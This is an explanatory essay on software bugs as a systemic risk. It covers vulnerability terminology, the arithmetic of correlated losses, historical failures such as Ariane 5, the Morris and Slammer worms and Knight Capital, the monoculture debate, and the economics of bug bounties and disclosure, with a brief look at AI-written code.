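# Software Bugs as a Systemic Risk, and What They Imply for AI-Written Code

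## How one software defect becomes a loss for thousands of organisations

A software defect, or bug, is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its makers did not intend. All large programs contain some, and most do little harm, such as printing the wrong date on a report. A few cost one company a lot of money. Fewer still are in software that thousands of organisations run, where a single mistake can stop all of them at once or open all of them to the same attacker. These defects are a systemic risk because the usual protection against bad luck, spreading it over many separate firms, fails when those firms depend on the same software.

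### The terms, with one example

Suppose a thousand firms run websites where customers upload photographs, and all of them shrink the pictures with the same free component, a ready-made piece of software that programmers build into their own. The component contains two mistakes. It turns some tall photographs on their side, and it never checks how long a caption is before storing it.

Both mistakes are defects, but only the caption mistake is a vulnerability, meaning a defect that an attacker can use to do something they should not be able to do. A stranger could use it to run their own program on the firm's web server, which specialists call remote code execution. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, a behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The sideways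 photographs annoy customers but do not let anyone break in, so the mistake behind them is not a vulnerability.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Someone who finds the caption flaw still has to work out how to use it to take control of a server, and for many vulnerabilities nobody ever develops an exploit. A patch is a change to software that removes a defect. The component's maintainer, the person responsible for it, is often an unpaid volunteer. The maintainer might publish a patch within a day, but each of the thousand firms remains vulnerable until it installs the patch. A vulnerability that attackers use before the maintainer knows of it or has a fix is called a zero-day, because the defenders have had zero days to prepare.

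Once the flaw is public, it will normally get an entry in the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The entry gives the flaw a number and a short record, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign the numbers, and many of them make the affected software. The yearly count of entries has grown steeply, but it measures how many flaws people disclosed that year, not how many exist.

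Most entries also carry a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates a vulnerability's potential severity from 0 to 10. On the current scale, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or higher "critical". The caption flaw would probably be rated critical. The score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, so a flaw scored 7.5 that criminals are using today deserves attention before one scored 9.8 that nobody has exploited.

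### Two routes from defect to loss

Software can fail without being attacked. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account of how this happens. A fault, the underlying cause, lies dormant until some condition activates it. It then produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. Many errors go no further, but a failure happens when an error reaches the service that users see. On the photograph sites, for example, a customer might innocently type an enormous caption that crashes the component and takes the site down with it.

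The other route requires an attacker. Avizienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, so the loss has two causes, the firm's own flaw and an outsider who exploits it. The same mistake can cause loss by either route, as in the caption. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers both routes by describing a vulnerability as a weakness that someone or something may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger".

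A crash is obvious, so engineers go looking for the cause, and the loss is mostly missed trade and the cost of repair. An intruder usually wants to go unnoticed and may copy data for months, and installing the patch does not recover what has already been taken. An accidental failure also happens only when something triggers the bug, whereas attackers look for ways to trigger it. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) describes opportunistic attackers who do not care whom they hit and standardise their methods to hit many targets cheaply. Such an attacker can use the same method against a thousand firms that share a vulnerable component.

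This route has become more common. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces the company's yearly study of data breaches, reports that 31% of the breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. That put software flaws ahead of stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. The data are from 2025 and cover only breaches, so they exclude outages that did not involve an attacker.

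### What makes a defect systemic

One defect can harm thousands of organisations largely because software is copied. Two bridges built from the same drawings rust at different rates, but two installations of the same program contain the same mistake and respond to the same input in the same way. Böhme and colleagues call a vulnerability "symptomatic" if it affects one firm, perhaps because the firm wrote its own software or set it up wrongly, and "systemic" if it exists in many firms because they all run a standard product. In 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and several co-authors attributed this danger to Microsoft's near-monopoly on desktop computers. Operating systems have become more varied since then, as Böhme and colleagues point out, but free components such as OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, run on all of them.

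The harm each copy can do depends on its privileges, the permissions the computer gives it. A photograph component with few permissions can damage photographs, but security monitors, backup tools and remote-management programs need to see and change almost everything on a machine, and organisations tend to install them on every machine they own. If one of these programs crashes, the machine may not start again, and an attacker who takes one over can control the machine.

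Automatic updates deliver patches to people who would never have installed them by hand, but they can also deliver a new defect everywhere before anyone has seen it fail. This happened in 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update. Resilient Cyber's *Systemic Concentrated Cyber Risks* repeats Microsoft's figure that the update affected about 1% of Windows devices.

A firm's software can also contain components the firm does not know about. Programmers declare the components they want, but those components need others, which may need more in turn. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted the components installed for 500 popular projects, 50 from each of ten collections of ready-made packages. In the main collection for Java, the average project declared 5.4 components and received about 75 more that its programmers had not asked for. JavaScript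 projects declared an average of 31 and received another 53. Projects in a collection for Apple devices declared about one component for every two projects and received almost no others. Fifty projects per collection is a small sample, and a few extreme cases raise the Java average, but in more than one language the undeclared components outnumbered the declared ones several times over.

A program inherits the flaws of its hidden components. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) traced the dependencies of 1,077,946 packages from npm, the main JavaScript collection, and checked every component against databases of known vulnerabilities. It found that 21.6% of the packages had at least one vulnerable component somewhere among their dependencies. A program may include a vulnerable component and never use the dangerous part, so the share that an attacker could harm is lower.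 Seven vulnerabilities made up a quarter of all the cases, and 23 made up half. This concentration makes a single defect dangerous, but it also means that a small number of repairs would do a lot of good if they reached everyone.

Repairs take a long time, however. Robinson and colleagues found that on average about four years and eleven months passed between the first flawed version of a package and a fixed one. Databases listed the vulnerability about 19 days after the fix was available, which is when downstream firms can begin their own repairs. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records for vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers are already using. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of affected installations were still unpatched four weeks after a flaw joined the list in 2025, up from 27%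 the year before. About 9%, or 47 million, had no near-term prospect of repair. The median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days, but the number of installations needing repair had risen from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Qualys sells the automated patching that Abbasi recommends, which is a reason for caution about the recommendation more than about the counts.

Firms have a legitimate reason to delay patching, because a poorly tested patch can break something the business depends on. Böhme and colleagues describe a trade-off between closing known holes fast and risking side effects. NIST's definition of *patching* includes adding features as well as making repairs, and each extra change might also go wrong.

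Firms also have a reason to underspend on security, because some of the benefit goes to the firms they are connected to. Böhme and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma between two connected firms that can each spend one or two units on security. Both are better off if both spend two than if both spend one. But each firm gains by spending one whatever the other does, so both spend one. The researchers could not find any measurement of this effect in a real network.

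### The arithmetic of shared failure

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a software failure that costs them $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year for each firm and $10 million for all of them together. That total doesn't depend on how the failures are related, because expected losses add up.

The spread around the total depends on whether the firms fail independently. For one firm, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year lies from the average, is the $1 million loss times the square root of 0.01 × 0.99, or about $99,500. If the firms fail independently, good luck at some partly offsets bad luck at others, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of firms. For 1,000 firms, it is about 32 times that of a single firm, or roughly $3 million. If one shared defect causes every failure, either all the firms fail or none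 does, and the standard deviation is 1,000 times that of a single firm, or about $100 million.

| 1,000 firms, 1% yearly chance, $1 million each | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | about $3 million | about $100 million |
| Chance of a year with no loss at all | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Money needed to cover 199 years out of 200 | about $19 million | $1 billion |

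The third row shows why shared defects are easy to ignore. In 99 years out of 100, the firms on the right see nothing wrong and might conclude that their software is excellent. Adding firms reduces the standard deviation relative to the expected loss only if failures are independent. With 10,000 firms it falls to about a tenth of the expected loss in that case, but remains at about ten times the expected loss if failures are shared.

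Real firms fall between the two columns. Suppose that in an ordinary year each firm has a 0.5% chance of failure, but that once in twenty years somebody finds a serious flaw in a common component and the chance rises to 10.5% for everyone. The average chance is still 1% and the expected loss $10 million, but the standard deviation is about $22 million, seven times the independent figure, although the firms never all fail together. Böhme and colleagues give a similar example with 200 firms, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected loss is $40 million. When a common event accounts for 30% of each firm's chance of loss, an insurer faces a real risk of a $100 million year. If the firms were independent, such a year would be more than ten standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen.

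Insurance depends on losses being independent, as in the left-hand column. An insurer with many independent customers can charge each one its expected loss plus a margin and be fairly sure it can pay its claims. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) explains why this doesn't work for software. One incident can hit many customers at once, and geography does not limit the damage. An insurer can avoid covering too many houses on one flood plain, but firms that share a component may be on any continent. For losses from common software, the paper suggests a model in which the failure rate varies at random for everybody together, much as in the example of the bad year in twenty. It treats contagion, such as a worm spreading from one machine to the next, separately and uses "systemic" only for that, though most people use the word for both.

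Insurers call this problem accumulation risk, and fear of it led reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to stop covering cyber losses in the early 2000s. It is hard to measure because estimating how losses move together takes even more data than estimating their average, and there is little data for either. The arithmetic above also assumes that each firm loses $1 million whatever happens to the others. When a thousand firms go down together, the suppliers and repair engineers they need may also be down or busy, so the loss per firm could well be higher.

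### Where AI-written code comes in

Black Duck (2026), a company that audits other firms' code, reports that in a year the number of files in a typical code base rose 74% and the number of components in an application rose 30%. It links the resulting problems to the scale and speed that AI coding tools make possible. Insurers also see AI models as a possible new shared component. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes accumulation risk from AI as low or manageable for now, but expects that to change quickly as more businesses depend on a few model providers.

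If AI helps people write more code faster, that could mean more flaws, including in components that thousands of organisations share. The same AI could also find and fix those flaws, perhaps faster than people ever have.

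## Costly failures before 2013: a rocket, the early worms and a trading firm

Engineers install spares to guard against breakdowns, but a spare doesn't help if it fails for the same reason as the original, as two copies of one program usually do. This weakness destroyed a rocket in 1996, and the early Internet worms exploited it on thousands of computers at once.

### Ariane 5: a spare with the same mistake

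On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, swerved off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded near the launch site in French Guiana. Six weeks later the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to one number too large for the space the software allotted to it.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its position and movement and sent the results to the main computer. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup. They had identical hardware and ran the same program, which the developers had reused almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.

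Part of that program aligned the unit's sensors before launch. Its results are meaningless after liftoff, yet it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let the crew restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The board presumed that they saw no reason to change software that worked.

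Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a value related to that speed grew far larger than it ever had before. The program failed when it tried to convert the value from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold numbers above 32,767. The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer treated the active unit's last output, which was diagnostic data, as flight data. It then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

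The programmers had found seven variables that might overflow in a conversion and protected four of them. They left the other three alone, partly to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80%, and partly because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small. That was true for Ariane 4, but nobody checked it for Ariane 5, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The partners also simulated the whole flight many times, but with software models in place of the two real units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, in part because they considered them already proven. The board concluded that including them could have exposed the failure.

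If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down at random during a flight, the chance that both do is one in a million, so a spare greatly reduces the risk. But if the 1 in 1,000 chance comes from a design mistake that stops a unit in certain conditions, the second unit is in the same conditions and stops too, so the chance of losing both is still 1 in 1,000. Both of the rocket's units were in working order when their software switched them off. The board criticised a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures.

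The board wrote that "software should be assumed to be faulty" until the best available methods show that it is correct, whereas the programme had assumed software was correct until shown to be at fault. It recommended running no function in flight that the flight does not need, simulating the complete flight with as much real equipment as possible, and making sensors send their best estimate instead of stopping transmission. It also asked that the documents justifying a design get the same attention as the code. The partners had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the reasoning was recorded in so much paperwork that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it.

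### Two worms, fifteen years apart

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On the evening of 2 November 1988, a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released one that got into computers through flaws in small utility programs. It affected machines running versions of the Unix operating system derived from BSD, the Berkeley edition (Spafford, *The Internet Worm Incident*). According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. GAO told Congress that the Internet had little more than 60,000 computers, so the worm may have infected as many as one in ten.

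The worm kept copying itself until the machines had no capacity left for other work. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, and it caused no permanent damage. GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have made it far more harmful. GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) listed what had helped it spread, including weak security at individual sites and the lack of a central point of contact for security problems. Before the end of November 1988, the Defense Department's research agency had set up such a contact, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, calls the worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

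By 2003 the network was thousands of times larger, and a worm called Slammer showed how little time defenders might have. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program, SQL Server 2000, and in a smaller edition that other companies built into their products. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread from traffic that reached unused or closely monitored parts of the Internet. The worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January and infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. This is a minimum, because a mistake in the worm's code kept many copies from ever contacting the addresses they were watching.

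*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes at that rate. Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, had a doubling time of 37 minutes, so reaching that total from one machine would take more than 11 hours. Slammer was faster because it fitted into a single small message and did not wait for replies, so each copy sent messages as fast as its connection allowed. After about three minutes, the copies were congesting the network and slowing each other down.

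Like the Morris worm, Slammer carried no instructions to destroy anything. Its traffic alone disabled parts of Bank of America's network of cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights. Many sites began blocking the worm's messages within an hour, even though it was a weekend. The blocking relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond to threats of this speed and that defences would have to be automatic. They also warned that little-used software was no longer safe. Attackers had seen little point in writing a worm for a program with only 20,000 copies on the Internet, but one like Slammer could reach them all in under an hour.

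Ten minutes was too short a time to react, but the owners of these machines had had six months to install a patch. David Litchfield, a researcher at a British security firm, had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released the patch before the flaw became public. According to *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), many owners had not installed it because ordinary users did not understand patching or want to learn about it, while operators of critical systems feared its side effects. In 2003, Microsoft had published 39 patches by mid-September, about one every six or seven days, and even willing users struggled to keep up.

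### Microsoft's answer and the monoculture argument

Microsoft had begun to change its approach to security a year before Slammer. In January 2002, after the Code Red and Nimda worms, Bill Gates sent employees a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing", which told them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for weeks to train its programmers and review old code. In 2004 it made a process called the Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for its main products. Developers had to consider likely attacks while designing a product, check the code with static analysis, which looks for known patterns of weakness without running the program, and pass a security review before release.

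These steps help with new software but do little for copies already installed, such as those of the product from 2000 that Slammer exploited. Still, they seem to have had an effect. A commentator at the research firm Securosis (2010) wrote that Microsoft had "dramatically" improved its products, which few people had expected in 2003.

In a paper published in September 2003, eight months after Slammer, Geer and six colleagues, including several of the best-known people in computer security, argued that better code would not be enough. They wrote that a few computers, such as those that run air traffic control, are unique and essential, and that a rich country can afford to guard them. They saw a greater danger in the millions of ordinary machines whose owners were not experts. Almost all of these ran Windows, so an attack that worked on one would work on the next, and each infected machine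 could attack others. Spare computers protect against random faults, they wrote, but not against an attack that can reach them all if they share the same vulnerability. They argued that the only protection is to use different kinds of computers. They called the lack of variety a monoculture, the farming term for a single crop grown everywhere, and claimed that monocultures "create aggregated risk like nothing else".

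They also argued that Microsoft made the danger worse by tying its programs together to stop customers leaving, which made the software complicated and therefore full of flaws. They put Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times the size of competitors' and assumed that complexity grows with the square of size, so they estimated that Microsoft's had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This estimate is the weakest part of the paper, because they derived it from a rule of thumb without counting any flaws. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish the specifications that rivals needed to connect to its products, and to ban any operating system from running on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government.

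The paper's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had campaigned against Microsoft in the antitrust case of the 1990s. Geer lost his job as technology chief of @Stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft, and believed the paper was the reason. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part (Fisher, 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*).

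Critics objected first to the expense. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a pair of short opposing essays, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft pointed out that an airline standardises on one type of aircraft, despite the risk of a design defect, because one type is cheaper to buy, fly and maintain. A company with several operating systems would also have to write its own applications several times. Aucsmith was right about what suits a single firm, but Geer and colleagues were concerned with everyone's security. As with security budgets, what suits each firm can leave all of them worse off.

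Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, cited Slammer against Geer in a 2004 public debate. The worm had slowed the whole Internet by infecting a tiny fraction of 1% of its machines. Charney argued that if so few machines could do that, the world would need millions of operating systems, not two. This is a strong argument against the 50% limit, since Slammer needed only one moderately popular database program. It applies less well to a worm that destroys data on the machines it infects, because that harm depends on how many machines share the flaw.

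Bradner (2004) called the monoculture warning "accurate but irrelevant" because nobody could name more than about three operating systems for personal computers. The previous section's example of 1,000 firms shows how much difference a few systems would make. If the firms are split evenly between two equally flawed programs that fail independently, the standard deviation of their total loss falls from about $100 million to about $70 million, but the chance of at least one disaster in a given year doubles to about 2%. With ten programs, the standard deviation falls to about $31 million, but the chance of a disaster rises to almost 10%.

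| Programs shared among 1,000 firms | Standard deviation of yearly loss | Chance of at least one mass failure in a year | Loss from one mass failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $100 million | 1.0% | $1 billion |
| 2 | about $70 million | 2.0% | $500 million |
| 10 | about $31 million | 9.6% | $100 million |

The expected loss is the same in every row. Two programs are worth having mainly if losing everything at once is much more than twice as bad as losing half. That may well be true for a country's banks or hospitals, and it is the best argument for the 50% limit.

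Bruce Schneier, one of the paper's seven authors, had second thoughts about it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) observes that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings, so the same attack does not work on all of them. Like Aucsmith, Schneier thought that the paper had understated the drawbacks of diversity. One system that experts have locked down is safer than two run by people with less expertise, and an attacker who needs only one way into a network can pick whichever system is weaker. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but put more weight on protecting the systems people already had.

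The US Air Force faced the same choice when it decided to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, held a workshop for it in October 2007 and reported the results in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). They divided attacks into three kinds. The first exploits errors in how an administrator or user set up a machine. Uniformity reduces these attacks because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and copy it everywhere. The second exploits programmers' errors, and is more dangerous when every machine has the same errors. The third exploits trust between machines on a network. Diversity makes this kind worse, since one weak computer may give access to the rest.

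They advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops because they believed configuration errors were the most common weakness, though they had no data to confirm this. For programming errors, they recommended artificial diversity. Windows Vista, then Microsoft's new operating system, arranged parts of itself differently in each computer's memory, so an attack that relied on one arrangement would usually crash the next machine instead of taking it over. This provides some of the benefit of diversity with a single operating system. But it works only some of the time, and it turns a break-in into an outage, which the military might not be able to tolerate either. It would not have saved Ariane 5, because both units would still have tried to convert the same oversized number.

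Geer took such changes as a concession. As Vista approached release, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer felt "total vindication", although the risks from Microsoft's dominance remained. Geer later acknowledged in ACM Queue that identical and varied computers each have advantages. By then the argument was also spreading beyond Windows. Coffee (2006), in *There's More than One Monoculture*, suggested that a single dominant operating system might be the least dangerous kind of monoculture.

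### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a failure confined to its own computers caused a loss that nearly destroyed the firm. The account of what went wrong comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

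Knight used eight servers to split its customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the markets. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors that day, and Knight had written code to take part. The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and reused the setting on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. A counter used to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. In 2005 programmers moved that counter to another part of the program, and nobody had tested Power Peg since.

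Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which now had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted. Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

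In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

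The old code was harmless until conditions changed, much like the alignment function on Ariane 5. The SEC put more emphasis on the safeguards that should have contained the mistake. A second check of the installation could have found the missed server. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked it to any control that would stop trading. Its main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

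Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 loss, Knight paid $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule on market access. By then Knight had merged with another trading company.

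The failure also complicates the case for diversity. The eighth server was dangerous because it differed from the other seven, the sort of configuration error that Birman and Schneider expected uniformity to prevent. But Knight's engineers then made all eight alike by putting the old code back on the seven that worked, which spread the fault to them.

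## How finding other people's bugs became paid work

David Litchfield, who did not work for Microsoft, was doing offensive security research, looking for flaws as an attacker would, when he found the flaw that Slammer exploited. In the early 1990s most people who did this work were unpaid, and software companies often treated them as a nuisance. By 2016 the US Defense Department was paying outsiders to break into its websites. This work makes software safer only if researchers find flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used, and experts have argued for twenty years about how often that happens.

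### From mailing lists to rewards

After the Morris worm, researchers could report a flaw to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which told the software's maker and usually published nothing until a fix existed. Many complained that makers left flaws unfixed while they were kept secret. From 1993 researchers could instead use Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish a flaw, sometimes with a working exploit. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that only publicity made companies repair their products. Opponents replied that it helped criminals. In October 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called full disclosure "information anarchy". The next year, readers who found Bugtraq too cautious started a rival list named Full Disclosure. It carried more than 1,600 messages in a single month of 2003,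 according to Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004).

Some evidence supported Culp's view. Rescorla cites measurements by Browne and colleagues, who saw few break-ins while only a description of a flaw was public and many more once someone released a tool for exploiting it. Rescorla found no good data for the opposing claim that embarrassment makes companies write safer software. Most researchers eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline.

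Netscape, which made the leading web browser, was the first well-known software company to pay for bug reports. In September 1995 two Berkeley graduate students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, showed that the browser's encryption keys were easier to guess than they should have been. The next month Netscape offered cash for reports of serious security flaws in the test version of its next browser, and merchandise for lesser ones. Few other companies did the same over the next several years.

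Brokers helped create a market for software flaws. The security company iDefense began buying them from outsiders in 2002, and TippingPoint's Zero Day Initiative followed in 2005. Both reported the flaws to the software makers, but gave their own customers protection first. In 2004, Mozilla started paying $500 for serious flaws in its Firefox browser. Google began paying for reports of flaws in Chrome in January 2010, usually $500, and extended the offer to its websites that November. From about 2012, firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd ran bounty programmes for other companies.

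The Defense Department hired HackerOne to run Hack the Pentagon, which lasted about four weeks in April and May 2016 and covered five public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and over 250 sent in at least one report. The department accepted 138 reports as genuine, new and eligible for payment. The programme cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per accepted flaw, and half of that went to the researchers. Ash Carter, then the defence secretary, said an ordinary contract for the same work would have cost more than $1 million. But Carter was promoting the programme, and the department did not pay a contractor to test the same sites for comparison.

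### From a report to a published fix

Suppose a researcher finds the caption flaw in the photograph component from the first section. The researcher writes a report that lists the affected versions, explains how to reproduce the problem and describes what an attacker could gain. The researcher sends it privately to the maintainer, to a bounty programme if there is one, or to a coordinator such as CERT if nobody answers. The recipient then reproduces the flaw, checks whether anyone has already reported it and rates its severity. This step, called triage, is much of the work because many reports are wrong or trivial.

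If the report is sound, the maintainer writes a patch and tests it on every supported version. Someone reserves a CVE number, but its public record stays empty for now. Because a thousand firms use the component, the maintainer may also warn the largest of them in confidence so they can prepare. On the agreed day, the maintainer publishes the patch with an advisory that names the flaw and credits the finder. The researcher may publish the technical details then or some weeks later. Once the patch is out, attackers can study it to learn which flaw it fixes.

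A disclosure deadline stops a software maker from delaying a fix indefinitely. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, which Google set up in July 2014 to look for flaws in any widely used software, gave makers 90 days before it published. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, Google allowed only seven days. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft protested that the decision hurt customers. A month later Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers with a patch already scheduled. In 2021 it began withholding technical details for 30 days after a patch, so that users had time to install it.

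The right length for a deadline depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw while the maker works on it. A long deadline does little harm if that almost never happens, but if it happens often, every extra week puts users in danger.

### The argument that finding flaws does not help

Rescorla's paper reached the Bugtraq list in January 2004 and annoyed many of its readers. It asked them to imagine being the first person to find a flaw in popular software. If the finder reports it, the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw and some of them break into machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Rescorla calls the damage from this the public cost. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no damage at all, because nobody else may ever find the flaw. But an attacker may find it, use it secretly for a while and cause a private cost. Defenders will eventually notice,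 and then the public cost follows as well. So reporting the flaw reduces the total damage only if

chance of rediscovery × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, the chance of rediscovery has to be above 80%. Rescorla thought secret attacks usually do little damage, because large-scale ones get noticed, and cited an estimate that flaws leak about a month after attackers discover them.

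Rescorla estimated the chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw by assuming that people find flaws in random order, which makes that chance no greater than the share of all flaws that are ever found. If researchers were using up the supply, new finds in an old program should become rarer. Rescorla looked for such a decline in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, which yielded 1,391 usable flaws after cleaning. Four operating systems had enough flaws to study separately: Windows NT 4.0 (111), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a statistically significant decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, the rate of discovery clearly declined for 1999, but not for 1997, 1998 or 2000.

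Rescorla also worked out the most favourable case for finding flaws, by pooling all the data and ignoring biases that exaggerate the decline. The fitted curve implies that half the flaws come to light within about 2.8 years. Even then, reporting a flaw brings its damage forward, and people generally prefer later harm to the same harm now, which economists account for with a discount rate. At 3% a year, discovery by an attacker has to be 12% more damaging than discovery by a friendly researcher for reporting to be worthwhile, and at 12% a year it has to be 52% more damaging. Rescorla doubted that it was, and recommended moving some effort from finding flaws to faster patching and better recovery. He made an exception for research into new types of flaw, and acknowledged that the data were poor.

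Readers objected mainly to the model's assumption that bugs are found in random order. One wrote that, in their experience, the bugs one person finds are likely to be found by others too. Rescorla conceded in reply that rediscovery "hasn't received enough study". Cramer (2004) made a similar criticism on Bugtraq. Seifried (2004) thought the calculation was irrelevant because criminals and their sponsors would keep looking for bugs whatever anyone else did. The model already includes attackers who search, so this does not refute it. But it compares the consequences of one flaw at a time, and the overall effect might be quite different if only attackers searched.

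### Evidence that old code does get safer

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested Rescorla's claim with better data on a single system. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first, and reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects would not either. They followed 15 versions from May 1998 to November 2005 and used the project's complete record of code changes to work out when each of 140 flaws had entered the code. Rescorla's data came from ICAT, which often failed to mention that a flaw also affected older versions, so flaws could look newer than they were.

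Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the first version, mainly because old code made up most of the system. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. According to the best-fitting statistical model, a new report arrived about every 20 days at the start and about every 42 days at the end, by which time people had found about two thirds of the original flaws. Progress was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them.

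That is close to Rescorla's best case of 2.8 years. So the two papers disagree more about whether the decline is real than about how fast flaws run out. OpenBSD is good evidence that the decline is real, at least for a project that works hard at security. But Ozment and Schechter did not measure whether reporting flaws prevented any break-ins, so their result does not refute Rescorla's argument about costs.

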